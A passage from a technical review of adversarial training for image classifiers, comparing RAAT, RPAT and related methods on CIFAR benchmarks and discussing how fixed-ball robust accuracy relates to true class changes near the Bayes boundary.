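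Shrinking the perturbations of the boundary samples barely changed robust accuracy, and shrinking them by a suitable amount improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images greatly reduced robustness. Wang and colleagues plot these results but don't give the values in the text, so the sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction.

The two groups probably differ greatly in size, which could explain much of the contrast. A ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training has robust accuracy about 36 points below its clean accuracy. If the distances at which images fail only under attack were spread evenly up to 8/255, only about 3.6% of all images would be boundary samples. Weakening the attack on so few images could hardly change robust accuracy much, whereas weakening it on all the others removes most of the adversarial training. A fairer test would weaken the perturbations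 for an equally large random group of images.

The result also concerns the network's boundary, not the Bayes boundary, because a change of 0.8/255 is less than one step on the usual colour scale and can't turn one object into another. The boundary samples are images that the network has learned badly.

### The RAAT training method

Wang and colleagues turned this observation into a method called Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT). RAAT first attacks each image with a tenth of the perturbation budget. If the network misclassifies the result, it trains on that weakly perturbed image. Otherwise, it trains on an image perturbed with the full budget.

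The second part of the method acts on images that the network classifies correctly. The program makes two versions of the image, x₁ and x₂, by random cropping and flipping. It attacks both within the full ball, which gives x̃₁ and x̃₂, and blends these in a random proportion β. The network should then predict the same blend of the answers it gives to the two unattacked versions. With x̃ for the perturbed image from the first part, the loss is

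$$L\big(p(\tilde x),y\big)+\mathrm{JS}\Big(p\big(\beta\tilde x_1+(1-\beta)\tilde x_2\big),\;\beta p(x_1)+(1-\beta)p(x_2)\Big),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one version and 0.7 on the other. For an equal blend of the attacked versions, the target is 0.8.

Boundary samples therefore still undergo full-strength attacks in the second term. RAAT weakens only the perturbations it pairs with the label, and it does not check whether the true class has changed.

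On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%, compared with ordinary adversarial training. With WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy rose by 0.05 points and robust accuracy by 0.8 points. All figures are averages of three runs. Under PGD with ten steps, robust accuracy on ResNet-18 rose by 2.7 points, more than twice the gain under AutoAttack, so here too testing with a weaker attack overstates the improvement.

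An older method, consistency training, achieves most of RAAT's improvement. It trains a network to make predictions that agree on two attacked versions of the same image, and reaches 83.42% clean and 47.72% robust accuracy on ResNet-18. RAAT is better by 0.27 and 0.22 points, about as much as the results vary between runs. Wang and colleagues report that both parts of RAAT contribute to its improvement, but their overall results provide little evidence that weaker perturbations near the boundary add much to existing methods.

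They also combined RAAT with ReBAT, which adjusts the balance between the attack and the training of the network. On PreActResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. They conclude that their method outperforms 11 others, including one that Wang and Liu proposed a year earlier. They list 82.27% and 50.75% for that method, but Wang and Liu reported 82.63% and 51.00%. With the original figures, the advantage shrinks to 0.13 points in clean accuracy and 0.65 points in robust accuracy.

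### Are hard examples learned too little?

Wang and Liu dispute the assumption behind many training methods that if an attack still fools a robust network on some image, the network hasn't learned that image well enough. They measured the average squared difference between a network's output scores before and after an attack, then compared the images on which the attack succeeded with those on which it failed.

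When a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images was tested with random noise, its scores changed more on the images it got wrong than on those it got right. The gap was smaller after training with random noise. After adversarial training, PGD with 20 steps changed the scores less on the images the network got wrong than on those it got right.

Wang and Liu conclude that the network has already learned the hard examples better than the others, in the sense that its scores for them are more stable. Its answers still change because these images are too close to the decision boundary. They think that stabilizing the scores further makes the problem worse, because the network learns to ignore perturbations that could have helped it place the boundary better.

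Their measurement supports the first part of this argument more than the second. Suppose a network gives one image scores of 8 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and an attack changes them to 4 and 2. The average squared difference is 10, but the answer is still "cat". For another image, the attack changes the scores from 2 and 1 to 1 and 2, which makes the answer wrong with an average squared difference of only 1. A small change in scores is enough to misclassify an image close to the boundary, so finding smaller changes among the failures doesn't show that too much stability caused those failures.

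The failures also include images that the network misclassified before the attack. In Wang and Liu's tests, this kind of network misclassifies about 17% of clean images and about 49% of attacked ones, so roughly a third of the failures are probably ordinary errors. For those images, we can learn little about robustness from the stability of the scores.

Their training method, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), adds a penalty to adversarial training. With z for the network's scores and m for the point halfway between the original image x and the attacked image x̃, the penalty is proportional to

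$$\Big\|z(m)-\tfrac12\big[z(x)+z(\tilde x)\big]\Big\|^2.$$

RPAT's penalty term encourages a network's scores to change steadily along the path of an attack. If the attack lowers the score for "cat" from 8 to 4, the score halfway should be 6. Wang and Liu describe this as encouraging the network's perception to change along with the perturbation, but a network whose scores don't change at all also has zero penalty. Better results with RPAT are therefore evidence for smoother networks and only indirect evidence for the theory about hard examples.

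Wang and Liu added the penalty to four training methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack improved in 9 of the 12 combinations. The largest joint gain was for consistency training on Tiny-ImageNet, where clean accuracy rose from 46.54% to 49.74% and robust accuracy from 17.60% to 18.84%. The worst result was with MART, a variant of TRADES, on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points and robust accuracy rose by 0.3.

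On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, consistency training with RPAT reaches 84.12% clean and 48.98% robust accuracy, both higher than RAAT's. RPAT treats images near the boundary the same as other images, so gains of this size don't require special treatment. On WideResNet-34-10, adding RPAT to ReBAT raises clean accuracy by 1.5 points and robust accuracy by 0.2 points. The network with 55.79% robust accuracy uses ReBAT and RPAT with CutMix, which pastes parts of one training image into another.

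### The results side by side

All figures are for an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and for CIFAR-10 unless the table names another dataset. The PGD attack uses 100 steps and five random starts. Methods can't be ranked directly across rows that use different attacks or models.

| Method | Source of the boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack | Model | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
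| Ordinary adversarial training | None, whole ball | 82.92% | 46.74% | AutoAttack | ResNet-18 | None |
| RAAT | The network being trained | 83.69% | 47.94% | AutoAttack | ResNet-18 | None |
| Consistency training with RPAT | None, whole ball | 84.12% | 48.98% | AutoAttack | ResNet-18 | None |
| Ordinary adversarial training, averaged parameters | None, whole ball | 87.66% | 52.65% | AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
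| Max-margin training | The network being trained | 87.80% | 43.10% | AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| ReBAT with RPAT and CutMix | None, whole ball | 87.57% | 55.79% | AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| TRADES with squared error | None, whole ball | 88.1% | 61.5% | AutoAttack | Larger network of Pang and colleagues | One million generated images |
| TRADES | None, whole ball | 84.92% | 55.40% | PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
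| SENSE-AT | The network being trained | 90.96% | 49.14% | PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| Instance adaptive training | The network being trained | 89.55% | 50.04% | PGD | Trained from the published code | None |
| Ordinary adversarial training, CIFAR-100 | None, whole ball | 56.56% | 25.02% | AutoAttack | ResNet-18 | None |
| Helper-based training, CIFAR-100 | A second network trained on clean images | 59.19% | 23.75% | AutoAttack | ResNet-18 | None |

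### What a fixed-ball score can settle

In all these fixed-ball tests, a method that respected the Bayes boundary perfectly could still be marked wrong for correct answers. The most accuracy it could lose this way depends on how many images can change class within the perturbation budget.

Suppose a reference classifier labels every original test image correctly, and let q be the share of images whose fixed ball contains another class according to that reference. For the remaining images, the constrained adversary may use the whole ball, so both scores agree. If A is a network's exact robust accuracy over the fixed ball, its accuracy against the constrained adversary satisfies

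$$A\;\le\;A_{\text{con}}\;\le\;A+q.$$

A lead of more than q in fixed-ball accuracy therefore remains a lead under the constrained measure. On WideResNet-34-10, max-margin training is 9.6 points behind ordinary adversarial training with averaged parameters. If the AutoAttack figures are exact, that order could reverse only if at least 9.6% of images can change class within the budget. RAAT leads ReBAT by 0.93 points, so a share of about 1% would be enough to put that lead in doubt. The blends of Kienitz and colleagues suggest a share of at most 0.3%, but they cover only one way an image might change class.

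Measuring constrained accuracy directly requires a reference that everyone trusts. If each network served as its own reference, its constrained accuracy would equal its clean accuracy, and ordinary training would score highest. Using a second network as the common reference would favour methods that produce networks similar to it, even in their mistakes.

People could instead check a sample of the errors. For the network with 55.79% robust accuracy, AutoAttack changes a correct answer to a wrong one on about 32% of CIFAR-10 test images. If annotators looked at a random 300 of these perturbed images and saw the original class in every one, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the true class had changed in at most 1% of all such images. Researchers would have to repeat the check for each network, because the attack finds different perturbations for each.

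Synthetic data don't require annotators, because the Bayes classifier is known. In an example from Kim and Wang, a perfect classifier and a poor one have the same fixed-ball robust accuracy. The example has two adjoining classes in a 60/40 split, and the thresholds 0.50 and 0.35 both have a fixed-ball error of 20% at a budget of 0.1. The 0.50 threshold is the Bayes classifier and has a constrained error of zero. The 0.35 threshold has a constrained error of 20%, more than half of which comes from mistakes on clean data.

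A known Bayes classifier also helps identify why another classifier fails. In Kim and Wang's Three Clusters data, the best straight boundary for clean data fails on 2.3% of points at a perturbation budget of 0.6, 50% at 1.0 and 99.9% at 1.6. The curved Bayes boundary fails on less than 0.1% at all three budgets. The restriction to straight lines must therefore cause the difference.

Three Clusters has only two coordinates, so it can't show how SENSE-AT performs on images. The artificial faces of Richardson and Weiss are more like real images. Training classifiers on those faces with SENSE-AT, RAAT and ordinary adversarial training would show how many of the remaining errors involve a real change of class, and whether any of the three methods produces a boundary closer to the true one.
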